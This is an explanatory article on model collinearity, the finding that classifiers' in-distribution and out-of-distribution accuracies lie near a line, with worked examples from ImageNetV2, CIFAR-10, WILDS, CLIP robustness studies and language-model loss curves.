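# Model collinearity: why classifiers keep their relative accuracy when the data distribution changes

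## What it means for classifiers to be collinear

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. When they test many classifiers on two datasets, they can plot each classifier as a point, with its accuracy on the first dataset on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the second on the vertical axis. The points often fall close to a single line, a pattern called model collinearity. Anyone who knows a classifier's accuracy on the first dataset can then make a good guess at its accuracy on the second.

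Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe how to build such a plot in *Accuracy on the Line*. They train a set of models on samples from one distribution, meaning one source of labelled examples, while varying the architecture, number of training examples, random seed and optimization algorithm. Then they test each model on held-out examples from that distribution and on examples from a different one. The share of correct answers is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the first test and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on the second. The difference between the two distributions is called the distribution shift.

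Even a slight shift in the data can lower accuracy substantially. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and for years it was the main benchmark for image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the original source, the website Flickr, and from a similar period. They also gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions. Image classifiers were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the new test set, called ImageNetV2, than on the original.

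The word "collinear" comes from Mania and Sra's *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), where they asked why classification models are "approximately collinear when evaluated on two data distributions". They use the word in its geometric sense, in which points are collinear if one straight line passes through all of them. This is unrelated to collinearity in regression, where input variables are nearly linear functions of one another, which makes their separate coefficients hard to estimate. Miller and colleagues call the pattern accuracy-on-the-line, and several later papers use that name.

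### Measuring how close the points lie

A model's residual is the vertical distance between its point and the line, which is the error in predicting its OOD accuracy from the line. R² summarizes the residuals of all the models in one number. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations of the OOD accuracies from their mean. R² is 1 when every point is on the line and 0 when the line predicts no better than the mean. According to *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a paper on tabular data, researchers usually use R² to judge whether the pattern holds and how strongly.

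R² can be high despite large individual errors when the models range widely in accuracy. Mania and Sra fitted a straight line to 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from about 21% to 83% and got an R² of 0.988. The largest residual was 4.4 points, which is more than enough to change the ranking of good models whose accuracies differ by a point.

Part of that misfit comes from the scale, because a straight line can go below 0% or above 100% and an accuracy cannot. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Recht and colleagues found that a model's new accuracy is about 1.69 times its old accuracy minus 72.7 points, which is negative for any old accuracy below 43%. The usual remedy is the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability a. This stretches both ends of the range. For example, 50% becomes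 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On the probit scale, the fit to the same 66 models has an R² of 0.998, and the largest residual shrinks to about one point.

### Equal losses, equal rankings and straight lines

Someone who claims that accuracy "carries over" from one distribution to another may mean that all models lose the same amount, that the models keep their order, or that their points lie on a line. These are different claims. Take three invented models, A, B and C, with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and four invented shifts:

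| OOD accuracy of A, B, C | Points lost | Order | On a line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 60%, 70% | 10, 10, 10 | kept | yes, slope 1 |
| 40%, 55%, 70% | 20, 15, 10 | kept | yes, slope 1.5 |
| 50%, 52%, 75% | 10, 18, 5 | kept | no |
| 70%, 60%, 50% | −10, 10, 30 | reversed | yes, slope −1 |

Equal loss is the strongest claim because it means the models lie on a line of slope one. Preserved order is a much weaker claim. If models A, B and C have OOD accuracies of 50%, 52% and 75%, they keep their order, but a line through A and C would put B at 62.5%, 10.5 points too high.

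Rank correlation measures only the order of the models. One version is Kendall's tau, which *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, uses to compare model rankings. Tau is one minus twice the share of model pairs whose order differs between the two rankings, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. For the shift that takes B to 52%, tau is 1 but R² is only 0.81, while for the shift that reverses the models, tau is −1 but R² is 1.

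For many purposes, only the ranking of the models matters. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for library-catalogue tasks, ranks 24 embedding models (programs that turn a text into a list of numbers) on two natural collections of records, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.958. For a related set of comparisons, the benchmark's preregistered rule required a rank correlation of only 0.6, which allows many models to change places. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also distinguishes rankings from scores. It treats using an ImageNet score to infer an error rate on other image problems as poorly supported, and using an ImageNet ranking to infer a ranking elsewhere as somewhat better supported.

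A line guarantees that models keep their order only if its slope is positive and the models are far enough apart in ID accuracy. The slope can be negative on real data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found subsets of standard OOD test sets, sometimes more than half of a set, on which higher ID accuracy predicts lower OOD accuracy. To see how far apart the models must be, suppose the line has slope b, no model is more than r above or below it, and two models differ by g in ID accuracy. In the worst case, the model with higher ID accuracy is r below the line and the other is r above it, so they are certain to keep their order only if b times g is greater than 2r.

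Sampling error adds to that. For a test set of 10,000 images, Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of at most ±1 percentage point. In their ImageNet results, PNASNet ranked first with 82.9% and NASNet fourth with 82.5%. On the new images, NASNet ranked first and PNASNet third, both with 72.2% after rounding. With gaps this small, the change in order is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models.

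### A worked example: ImageNet to ImageNetV2

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, published the coefficients of the line for 50 pretrained ImageNet models:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = 0.946 · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − 0.309

The linear fit on the probit scale has an R² of 0.997. A model with an ID accuracy of 76% has a probit value of 0.706. Multiplying this by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.359, which Φ converts to a predicted accuracy of 64.0% on the shifted data. For a model with an ID accuracy of 80%, the same calculation takes 0.842 to 0.487, or 68.7%. The weaker model loses 12.0 points and the stronger one loses 11.3, so they keep their order and the gap between them grows from 4 points to 4.7.

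The gap grows even though the slope is below one because the slope, 0.946, is measured on the probit scale. The shift moves both models towards 50%, where a given step on that scale corresponds to more percentage points of accuracy. Recht and colleagues fitted a line on the plain accuracy scale to their own collection of models, with new accuracy equal to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. This line gives 64.2% and 68.6% for the two models, less than a fifth of a point from the probit fit.

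Miller and colleagues suggest how near the line the points must be for models to count as collinear. They conjecture that, for shifts such as this one, a probit line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for every model trained by empirical risk minimization on the training distribution. Empirical risk minimization is ordinary training that makes the average error on the training examples small. If they are right, two such models can change order only when their predicted OOD accuracies differ by less than two points. Between 76% and 80% on the ImageNetV2 line, that corresponds to an ID gap of roughly 1.7 points, so the pair in the example, which is four points apart, should keep its order.

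### Distance from the line as a measure of robustness

The line also gives a baseline for models that someone has tried to make robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts. This is a residual with a sign. They fit β only to standard models, the ones whose makers took no special measures for robustness, and they use the logit scale, a close relative of the probit.

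Two hypothetical models motivate the definition of effective robustness. Under the shift, one falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. The ImageNetV2 line of Baek and colleagues predicts an OOD accuracy of 68.7% for a model at 80% and 81.7% for one at 90%. Relative to these predictions, the first model has an effective robustness of 6.3 points and the second −5.7 points.

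Positive effective robustness does not prove that a model is good. Miller and colleagues point out that a model on the line can gain it if random labels replace its answers on some share of the inputs. As that share grows, the model's accuracies move towards chance along a path that is straight on the plain scale but curved on the probit scale. With a thousand classes, replacing half the answers of the 80% model above this way lowers its ID accuracy to about 40% and its OOD accuracy to 34.4%. The ImageNetV2 line predicts 29.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the model has gained 5.2 points of effective robustness. To guard against this, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, which is −34.3 points here. They require a useful intervention to have positive values of both.

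### Why a line is surprising

The theory that came before these plots gave no reason to expect a line. Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers that learn from one distribution, the source, and have to work on another, the target. Its classical results are bounds, and the simplest of them takes two steps to derive. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one event. That a given model answers correctly is an event. No model's accuracy can therefore change by more than the distance:

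|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D and D′ are the two distributions. If a model falls from 76% to 64%, the distance between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 must be at least 0.12. Suppose it is exactly 0.12, the most favourable case. The bound then allows a model at 76% to land anywhere from 64% to 88%, and a model at 80% anywhere from 68% to 92%. The better model could sink to 69% while the weaker one rose to 85%, and the bound would still hold.

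Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, tightened the argument. Total variation counts every possible event, most of them irrelevant to the classifiers at hand, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They fix a class of classifiers and bound the target error of each member h. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

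ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates on source and target. The middle term is the largest change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers in the class disagree, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Both added terms are the same for every h, so the upper bounds on target error follow the order of the source errors, but the target errors themselves may be in any order. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same general construction in the field's later cornerstone results, with a divergence linking the source risk to an upper bound on the target risk.

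A bound of this kind makes OOD accuracy predictable only when the distance is small, and then the two accuracies are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues stress that the ImageNet models lie well below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal, yet their OOD accuracy is still predictable. The bounds are correct, but they have to allow for the worst case because they cover every classifier in a class, including many that no one would ever train. The regularity must have a narrower source, either in the classifiers that people actually train or in the shifts on which they test them. Mania and Sra looked for it in the classifiers, which tend to get the same examples right.

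## What repeated testing of existing models shows

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check for overfitting. Researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting models, scoring them on the same test images and keeping whatever raised the score. That process can fit models to quirks of one test set, so that they lose some of their accuracy on new images. If this had happened, later models, which had been through more rounds of the process, should lose more accuracy, and a plot of new against old accuracy should flatten out towards the right.

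### Two rebuilt test sets

The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, known as CIFAR-10.1, came from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which students had also done for the original set. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and ticked those showing a given class of object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class and sample new photographs to match it.

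The tests covered 34 existing model designs on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, using already trained copies where possible. The models span about a decade of research, from methods that preceded convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for images at the time, to the best models of 2018.

Every model lost accuracy. The losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2.9 to 15.4 points. On ImageNet the neural networks lost 10.3 to 13.6 points (11 to 14 in the paper's abstract). Sampling error is too small to explain these losses, since even a 99.99% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images extends at most two points either way. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss to about five years of progress in the field.

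The models' ranking, however, hardly changed. On ImageNet, 39 of the 2,211 pairs formed by the 67 models changed order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.96. On CIFAR-10, 25 of 561 pairs changed order, for a tau of 0.91. On both datasets, every pair that changed order had original accuracies within 0.8 points of each other. Roughly 230 of the ImageNet pairs were that close, and about one in six of them changed order.

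Both fitted lines have slopes above one, even at the lower ends of their 95% intervals (1.63 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 for ImageNet). Each percentage point gained on the old images therefore went with a gain of more than one point on the new images, which is the opposite of what overfitting should produce. This test would miss overfitting if years of reuse had increased the drop in accuracy from old to new images by the same number of points for every model, because the slope would not change.

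A second check makes that less likely for ImageNet. The team trained a common network, ResNet-50, five times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training images and replacing them with the original test images. The right label was among the network's five best guesses for about 92.6% of the held-out images, 92.5% of the original test images and 84.7% of the new ones. So the original test images were not unusually easy for it. Researchers also tune models for high training accuracy, which leaves a little doubt, but the natural explanation is that the new photographs are harder.

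The new test photographs are harder because of how people selected them. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates as the matched set. For one, they sampled only photographs that at least 70% of workers had ticked. For the other, they took the ten most-ticked photographs in each class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the matched set and by 3.2 on the 70% set, and it rose by 2.1 on the most-ticked set. These changes span about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the collection, excluding AlexNet (an early network from 2012) and a few models with similar accuracy. Yet the plots for all three sets show a good linear fit. A plot for the first draft of the matched set, before they removed unsuitable images by hand, also shows a good linear fit, so a single lucky selection of photographs cannot explain the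 pattern.

### The weakest models

Mania and Sra fitted their lines to 66 of the 67 ImageNet models, leaving out one of the three that use Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became standard. Much of the probit scale's advantage over the plain scale comes from the least accurate models. They got almost as good a fit on the plain scale, with an R² of 0.997, by letting the line bend at the sixth-weakest model.

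The bend is visible in the results for the three Fisher vector models. The table compares their measured accuracy on the new images with predictions from two lines: the plain line of Recht and colleagues, which has slope 1.11, and the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted to a separate collection of 50 pretrained models.

| Fisher vector model | Original accuracy | Plain line | Probit line | Measured on new images |
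|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 35.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% | 24.1% |
| Middle | 28.3% | 11.2% | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| Smallest | 21.2% | 3.3% | 14.3% | 15.0% |

The plain line is off by up to 11.7 points and the probit line by no more than one. Fisher vectors summarize hand-designed features of an image, such as the directions of edges, and have little in common with a deep network. A line that other researchers fitted to other models still predicts the accuracy of Fisher vector models almost correctly, which is stronger evidence for the pattern than another high R² would be.

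### Other shifts and other tasks

ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, since its makers tried to avoid any shift. Taori and colleagues, who proposed effective robustness, collected a wider range of shifts for ImageNet models. According to Mania and Sra, some of these shifts produce a linear trend and others do not. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because existing classifiers tend to get them wrong, falls in between. Taori and colleagues found that a line with one bend fits the models fairly well there. Choosing photographs this way should produce a bend, because models similar to the ones that failed on them will all score close to zero, and accuracy can rise only among better models.

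The broadest survey is that of Miller and colleagues, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations of the models and their training checkpoints. They included old methods on purpose, among them nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training example), random forests and kernel machines. They chose shifts of four kinds:

- new test sets that imitate an old one, such as CIFAR-10.2
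- existing benchmarks that share a set of labels, such as CINIC-10, which has the classes of CIFAR-10 but images from ImageNet
- artificial changes to test images, such as added fog
- shifts from real applications, which they took from a benchmark called WILDS

The table gives some of their results on the probit scale. The last column is the square root of 1 − R², the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the standard deviation of the models' OOD accuracies.

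| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² | Remaining scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 | 24% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 | 6% |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 | 13% |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 | 34% |
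| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 | 68% |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these because the shift is large and nobody designed it to be benign. The models were trained on images from 2002 to 2013, and their OOD accuracy was measured on images from 2016 to 2018, in whichever region of the world they did worst. A line still accounts for nearly all of the differences in OOD accuracy between models.

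On iWildCam, the linear trend is weak for models trained from scratch. The task is to identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from cameras at new locations, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. For these models, the scatter around the line is two thirds as large as the scatter of the accuracies themselves, so predicting a model's accuracy from the line is only moderately better than guessing the average. Models pretrained on ImageNet follow a separate, tighter line. Comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch therefore requires knowing which line each belongs to, because ID accuracy alone doesn't show which is better on new cameras.

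The table also has a selection effect. It lists the shifts on which Miller and colleagues had found a linear trend, so the proportion of high values does not show how often a new shift will produce a high value. Elsewhere in the paper, they report shifts with weak trends or none, including Gaussian noise and tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data.

For text, the main early evidence comes from tests on SQuAD, a benchmark on which a model answers questions about short passages. Miller and colleagues list SQuAD, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten digits of MNIST among the benchmarks whose reconstructions gave new accuracies almost perfectly linear in the old ones. Mania and Sra credit the question-answering result to *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), by John Miller, Karl Krauth, Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt. Recht and Schmidt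 had also worked on the ImageNet reconstruction, so the two results share a method and part of a team. The two closely matching rankings in SHELF, the library-catalogue benchmark, are more recent and come from a different kind of task. They concern only the order of the models and do not establish a linear relationship between accuracies.

### Accuracy range and close competitors

Most of these studies summarize their results with R², and R² depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Suppose the line has slope b, the ID accuracies have standard deviation σ and the residuals have standard deviation s. If the residuals are unrelated to ID accuracy, then

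R² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

R² can take almost any value while the residuals stay the same, because it also depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. With a slope of 1.1 and residuals of half a point, R² is 0.44 for a group of models whose ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It is 0.83 if the standard deviation is one point, 0.99 at four points and 0.998 at ten, although the line is equally accurate in all four cases.

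Nine of the 67 ImageNet models have original accuracies between 73.3% and 74.4%. Within this group R² is only about 0.10, although a line fitted to the nine models misses their new accuracies by only half a percentage point on average. Of all the pairs in the table that change order, the pair with the largest gap on the new images is also in this group. NASNet-Mobile was half a point ahead of BN-Inception on the original images, 74.0% to 73.5%, and 1.3 points behind on the new ones, 60.8% to 62.1%. R² can be high even over a fairly narrow range. It is about 0.98 among the eleven best models, whose original accuracies lie between 80.1% and 82.9%.

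A high R² does little to identify the single best model on a new test set. The probit fit has an R² of 0.998, yet the top four models on the original images ranked third, fourth, second and first on the new ones. Five of the six pairs changed order, including PNASNet and NASNet, for a tau of −0.67. The new order is probably due to chance, and choosing the wrong model would have lowered accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

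The same consideration applies to a recent study that seems to contradict the pattern. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, on eight datasets derived from ImageNet or modelled on it. These included sketches, artistic renderings, corrupted photographs and computer-generated images. For each dataset they calculated Kendall's tau between ID and OOD performance, and they describe the correlation as "not very high". It was highest on ImageNet-P, which contains the mildest changes. The architectures with the best ID accuracy for their size were generally not the best under the shifts.

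Their models come in three size classes of 1,000 architectures each, and the ID accuracies within these classes span only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points. In the results of Recht and colleagues, a 95% interval for a single model on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images is about 0.7 points wide, which is more than the full range of the third class. Comparisons on shared images are somewhat more precise than that interval implies, but a ranking of 1,000 models within half a point must still be partly noise. ID accuracy was also an unreliable guide to the order of models this close together in the ImageNetV2 results.

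Noise and a narrow range do not fully explain Ho and colleagues' results. In the class with an ID range of 1.06 points, accuracies on a set of computer-generated images spanned 9.79 points. A line as steep as the ImageNetV2 line would give a span of only about 1.2 points. Part of the extra variation is associated with the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each patch. In the middle class, OOD accuracies fall into two clusters. Most architectures with a dimension of 320 are in the lower cluster, and those with 384 or 448 tend to be in the upper one. A design choice can evidently affect accuracy on these shifts more than its effect on ID accuracy would suggest.

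This result counts against the idea that ID accuracy can pick the best of many similar architectures under any shift. It is weak evidence about collinearity on ImageNetV2, which was not among the eight datasets, or among models whose accuracies differ by several points. The 3,000 architectures were also not trained independently. To save computing time, Ho and colleagues took each group of 1,000 from one large trained network, so all the weights come from three training runs.

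### What the tested models have in common

Dependence between models is a problem for the earlier studies as well, because public collections contain many near-copies. The eleven best ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' study include only seven architectures, four of which appear twice, in versions from different software libraries. Each copy adds a point to the plot but almost no new information, so a confidence interval calculated as if every model were a separate observation will be too narrow.

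The models also share their training data and much of their training procedure. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers usually train every network on one fixed training set, with variants of one optimization method, and discard settings that fail to reach high training accuracy. This leaves only a small part of all possible classifiers, which they offer as one possible reason why overfitting was so mild. Because of this selection, a plot of such models can establish that published classifiers tend to be collinear, but not whether a classifier trained differently would fall on the same line.

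Human beings may well not lie on the same line as the models. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues compared people's accuracy on the old and new images that were hardest for the models, and found no significant difference. The new images seem to be harder only for the trained models. If so, the line must depend on more than the two sets of images, because otherwise every classifier, including people, would lie on it.

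The Fisher vectors show that the pattern does not require a shared architecture. An existing CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand small malicious changes to the pixels also fell almost exactly on the line. Both results narrow the possible explanations, but neither isolates a cause. Published models differ in architecture, size, training recipe and date all at once, and newer models tend to be better in several of these respects. Mania and Sra say at the end of their paper that they do not know whether classifiers resemble one another because of their training data, the kinds of model that people choose or something else.

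## What happens when training is varied on purpose

Researchers can find out which differences between published models matter by training new models that differ in only one factor. If changing that factor moves a model along the line, its OOD accuracy changes only as much as its new ID accuracy predicts. A move off the line means the factor affects OOD accuracy in a way that ID accuracy does not predict.

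### Settings, training time and amount of data

Miller and colleagues ran three such experiments on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test set. In the first, they varied the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. These controlled the model's size, the optimization algorithm and the regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. In the second, they tested each network after every epoch, or complete pass through the training data. In the third, they trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ranging from 1% (500 images) to 80%.

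In all three experiments, the models stayed on the line that fits the rest of the collection, with an R² of 0.99 each time. When a large network trained on few images, a small network trained on many and a network stopped halfway through training have the same ID accuracy, they also have nearly the same OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbour models also lie on this line, as do kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images.

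The accuracies are so widely spread that models can be a point or so off the line even with an R² of 0.99. But if any of the three ingredients had given models extra robustness, it would have moved them all to the same side of the line, and none did. Miller and colleagues got the same result on CINIC-10, foggy CIFAR-10 images, the FMoW satellite images and YCB-Objects, a set of computer-rendered objects whose orientation the model has to estimate.

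### Training data from elsewhere

All those models learned from a single distribution of images, but many current models learn from at least two. Developers first train them on a large general dataset (pretraining) and then on the training set for a specific task (fine-tuning). Miller and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on three tasks and compared them with models trained from scratch.

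Pretraining raised accuracy on both the original and the shifted data in all three tasks. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, the fine-tuned models were further up the same line as the models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from automatic cameras, they formed the separate line already described. Hyperparameters can also change the relation between the two accuracies in pretrained models, as weight decay (a regularization setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero) did on iWildCam.

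Miller and colleagues conjecture that iWildCam is different because of its viewpoints. ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, while the iWildCam training cameras cover fewer, so pretraining may teach a network to handle the unfamiliar angles of the new cameras. This would help little with satellite images, which are all taken from above. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by pretraining on images with a restricted range of viewpoints.

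They also tested models without any fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot use. ImageNet includes the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they gave resized CIFAR-10 images to ImageNet models and allowed only answers matching those classes. The resulting points lie near a different line, closer to the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal but still below it. These models never trained on CIFAR-10, so their smaller drop in accuracy suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on it. The remaining drop suggests that the new images are also harder for current methods.

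Neither test set comes from a zero-shot model's training distribution, even though the horizontal axis is labeled "in-distribution". A zero-shot model may therefore lie above the usual line because it lacks the advantage other models get from training on the first test set's distribution, not because it is unusually good on the second.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Pretrained models can leave the line during fine-tuning and then return to it. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested models after every epoch of fine-tuning. Some were pretrained on JFT, a Google-internal collection of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Others were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Effective robustness generally rose at first, peaked, and then declined as training converged. Models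 trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

Effective robustness declined because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts, although both accuracies kept rising. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 76% to 80% on ImageNet and from 67% to 69% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 64.0% and 68.7%, so the model's effective robustness drops from 3.0 points to 0.3. Stopping training at the peak of effective robustness would give a less accurate model on both test sets.

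Whether the effect disappears completely depends on the shift. Andreassen and colleagues tested one fine-tuned model on three shifted versions of ImageNet. The model ended up on the line for ImageNetV2 but stayed above it for ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ObjectNet (objects shown from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds). Miller and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and iWildCam differ in the same way.

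The height of the peak depends mostly, but not entirely, on data. It rose with the size and diversity of the pretraining set, although it levelled off for the largest samples of JFT, perhaps because the number of training steps was fixed. Larger networks also had higher peaks. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the 5,000 easiest, even for networks without pretraining, but both choices gave lower final accuracy than 5,000 random images. Training on a random subset of the data keeps a model on the line, but choosing the subset by difficulty changes the distribution and can move the model off it.

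Forgetting, at least as measured by ImageNet accuracy, poorly explains why the network loses effective robustness during fine-tuning. In the 2022 version of their paper, Andreassen and colleagues took a ResNet-18 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original set of class labels and varying the difficulty of the images during training did not help either.

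In the comparison, 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model. At its peak, the best JFT model classified about a tenth of these correctly, 237 images from 198 classes. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images and found no common pattern.

According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Wortsman, Ilharco, Kim and colleagues (2022) later kept much of the robustness by averaging the weights of a zero-shot model with those of its fine-tuned version. Standard fine-tuning gave 86.2% on ImageNet and an average of 68.6% on five shifted datasets, and the averaged model reached 87.1% and 77.4%. The 8.8-point gain on the shifted datasets is far larger than any of the ImageNet lines described so far would give for a 0.9-point gain on ImageNet. The method was at first limited to models of the same type as CLIP.

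### Which ingredient makes CLIP robust

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and accompanying text from the web. The training made the representation of each image similar to that of its own text and dissimilar to those of other texts. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose description best matches the image. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP loses about 6.

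CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet classifier in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss, an objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They ruled out size based on earlier experiments with random subsets of a training set, such as those on CIFAR-10.

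To isolate the effect of language, they needed images with both class labels and natural captions. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images, and 94% of these texts contained the class name. They then trained one model on the images and texts using CLIP's method, and another with the same image network on the images and labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Replacing the captions with simple phrases that name the class raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5% but did not improve effective robustness. Starting with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model also raised accuracy without adding effective robustness.

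The reverse experiment started from data that does produce robust models. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, have more effective robustness than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a network trained on these images without any text and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11.4% of images whose captions mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under the shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to that of the CLIP model, although its training used no language model.

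Neither of the two remaining candidates, contrastive losses and class descriptions, explained CLIP's effective robustness. Several networks trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different class descriptions, some increased CLIP's effective robustness, but only by lowering its accuracy. Relative robustness is meant to detect this kind of false gain.

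These experiments are strong evidence that the training distribution matters and that language has no direct effect. Language matters indirectly because captions let developers train on varied images that nobody has labelled. The evidence that diversity itself matters is weaker, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many other ways, including how closely their images resemble each shifted test set, and Fang and colleagues did not vary these separately. The models in their controlled comparisons are also much less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP.

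The pretraining distribution alone does not determine whether a model is robust. Andreassen and colleagues tested a version of CLIP with a final layer trained on ImageNet and the rest of the network left unchanged, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about zero. They also used a JFT model zero-shot, by matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes. It had as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. The robust models in both studies learned from broad data and had little or no training on ImageNet, which fits the zero-shot results on CIFAR-10.

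Vision transformers use attention weights to determine how much each part of an image draws on the others. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the structure of these weights by controlled amounts in paired training runs with the same random seed. The largest change was half the difference between fine-tuned models and distilled ones, which learn by imitating another model. At matched accuracy, effective robustness did not change enough to meet the preregistered threshold of one percentage point. A visible difference between robust and ordinary networks may therefore be unrelated to their robustness.

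### Loss curves of language models

Studies of language models have found a similar division between data and architecture, but they measure loss instead of classification accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. For a multiple-choice task, these studies calculate the loss only on the correct answer.

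Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six text and code datasets, with 88 models of different sizes and training budgets per dataset. For a model trained on one dataset and tested on another, they fitted the curve

L_test ≈ K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on this data could reach, even with unlimited size and data. The curve is a straight line if κ is 1, and K is then its slope. Many of the fitted curves between datasets are close to straight, but not all. Models trained on ordinary web text, for example, gain less and less on program code as their loss on web text falls. Curves for multiple-choice tasks bend more, often in the opposite direction. As long as K and κ are positive, a lower training loss still predicts a lower test loss, so a bent curve preserves the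 order of the models just as a rising line does.

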